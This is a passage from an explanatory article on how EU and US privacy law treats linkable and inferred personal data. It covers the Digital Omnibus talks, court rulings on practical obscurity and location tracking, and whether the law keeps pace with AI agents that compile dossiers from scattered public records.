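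On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed their position in the Council of the EU, which has to negotiate the final law with the European Parliament. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they kept the existing definition of personal data. New wording would clarify pseudonymisation and when a person is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). An earlier Council working paper would have moved part of Recital 26 into the binding articles and asked the EDPB for an opinion on when pseudonymisation is effective. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which supports reform, objects that the Council was giving more power to the regulators whose broad readings had made reform necessary.

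Negotiations can't start until Parliament has its own position. Its members discussed a first draft in July. Parliament had paused its talks by 7 December because of a split within its largest group, the EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus* from Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business federation that wants simpler rules. The current definition therefore still applies.

Cheap agents would reduce the effect of the Commission's version even if it became law. A broker would struggle to defend the claim that it can't identify the people in its location traces if an ordinary AI subscription were enough to name many of them.

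### Facts that nobody stated

European law also covers some facts a person never disclosed. Lithuania required certain people in publicly funded posts to declare their private interests, including their partner's name, and put much of this online to prevent corruption. In case C-184/20, the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that publishing a partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation. The GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive data such as sexual orientation, and the Court held that this protection extends to sensitive facts a reader can work out by comparison or deduction.

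Deducing someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name takes one step, but a model can take many more, for example when it infers an illness from complaints about a diet, a weekly appointment and a change of job. If every text that allows such an inference counts as sensitive, the category could cover most people's posting histories, and companies would need a special justification to process ordinary conversation. Counting only obvious deductions would leave people with less protection as models learn to make less obvious ones. The ruling also doesn't establish how reliable an inference has to be, which matters because models often guess attributes wrongly.

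California's privacy law explicitly treats inferences as personal information when a business draws them to create a profile of someone's preferences, behaviour, abilities or similar traits. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that a business must show people these inferences on request, even if it drew them from public sources that it wouldn't have to disclose. The business does not have to reveal its method if that is a trade secret.

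These rights have limits. California's general right to deletion covers information that a business collected *from* the person, so an inference drawn from other people's posts may remain. The law also applies only to businesses above certain thresholds. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities. Someone who uses an agent to profile a former partner and shows nobody the result could try to rely on that exemption, but the company that provides the agent could not.

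### Obscurity and aggregation in the United States

The Supreme Court introduced the term "practical obscurity" in its 1989 opinion in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Journalists had used the Freedom of Information Act to request a man's criminal record from the FBI. They argued that little privacy remained in the arrests and convictions in such a record, because many of them are public somewhere. The Court disagreed, recognising a privacy interest in keeping the scattered entries from being compiled into a single summary. It also held that the Act is meant to reveal what the government is doing, which a private citizen's record seldom does.

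In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court applied similar reasoning to movements. The police had obtained 127 days of phone location records, with nearly 13,000 points, without a warrant. The Court found that a long record of someone's movements reveals far more than a single sighting in public, including the person's family, political and religious ties. It also noted that phone tracking was cheap compared with older methods of surveillance. The police generally need a warrant for such records, at least when they cover seven days or more.

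Under both rulings, a collection can invade privacy even if its parts do not, but both restrict only the government. *Reporters Committee* lets an agency withhold a summary it has already compiled, but does not stop a private person from compiling one. *Carpenter* limits what the police can demand from a phone company without a warrant, but federal agencies have bought location data from brokers instead.

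State privacy laws restrict companies, but many exempt publicly available information. Virginia's exemption, which is typical, covers government records and anything a business reasonably believes a person has made available to the general public, unless the person restricted it to a particular audience. An agent that combines a forum post, a staff page and a property record may therefore use only exempt material. Its conclusion might still be personal data, because an address that appears on no page is arguably not public. But the law largely doesn't restrict collecting and comparing the material, even though the effort this required used to keep people obscure.

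Europe has no such general exemption. The closest parallel to the American obscurity cases is *Google Spain* (2014). A man objected that a search for his name led to old newspaper notices about the forced sale of his property over debts. The Court of Justice held that Google could be required to remove the links, even though the newspaper had published the notices lawfully and could leave them online. It reasoned that searching for a person's name gives anyone a structured overview of that person's life, drawn from information that would otherwise be very hard to connect.

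A dossier written by an agent is also a structured overview, so the same reasoning should apply to it. The remedy may help less, though, because it removes links only from searches on the person's name. An agent can still reach the page by searching for an employer, a street or a hobby.

### Research, journalism and open records

Stricter rules on linkable data would hinder research. Researchers need detailed interviews and records to study how people live and work, and others need the same data to check their results. Anonymising the data well enough to withstand agents makes it less useful, as Li and colleagues' tests showed. Restricting data to approved researchers preserves more detail and makes access part of the legal assessment, but it excludes outsiders who might find mistakes. The Council's position would exempt scientific research from some GDPR obligations.

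Journalists link scattered records to expose corruption and fraud, and an agent could let a small newsroom do work that once took a large team. A general ban on linking would also shield corrupt officials. The GDPR therefore requires member states to make exceptions for journalism where these are needed to protect free expression. The US exemption for public information also protects free expression, since the Supreme Court has repeatedly sided with people who published true information they had obtained lawfully.

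The people described in published data have their own interests, but usually no say in what others publish about them. A land register helps buyers and makes hidden wealth easier to trace, but it also lists the homes of people hiding from someone. In the Lithuanian case, the Court accepted that fighting corruption was an important aim but found that publishing partners' names online went further than necessary. The authorities could check those names for conflicts of interest without making them public.

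New Jersey passed a similarly narrow law after a gunman went to a federal judge's home in 2020 and killed her son. The law lets judges, prosecutors and police officers demand that companies stop disclosing their home addresses, while other records about them stay open. It does not cover most other people who might need the same protection, such as someone who has left a violent partner. Data brokers have challenged the law as a restriction on free speech.
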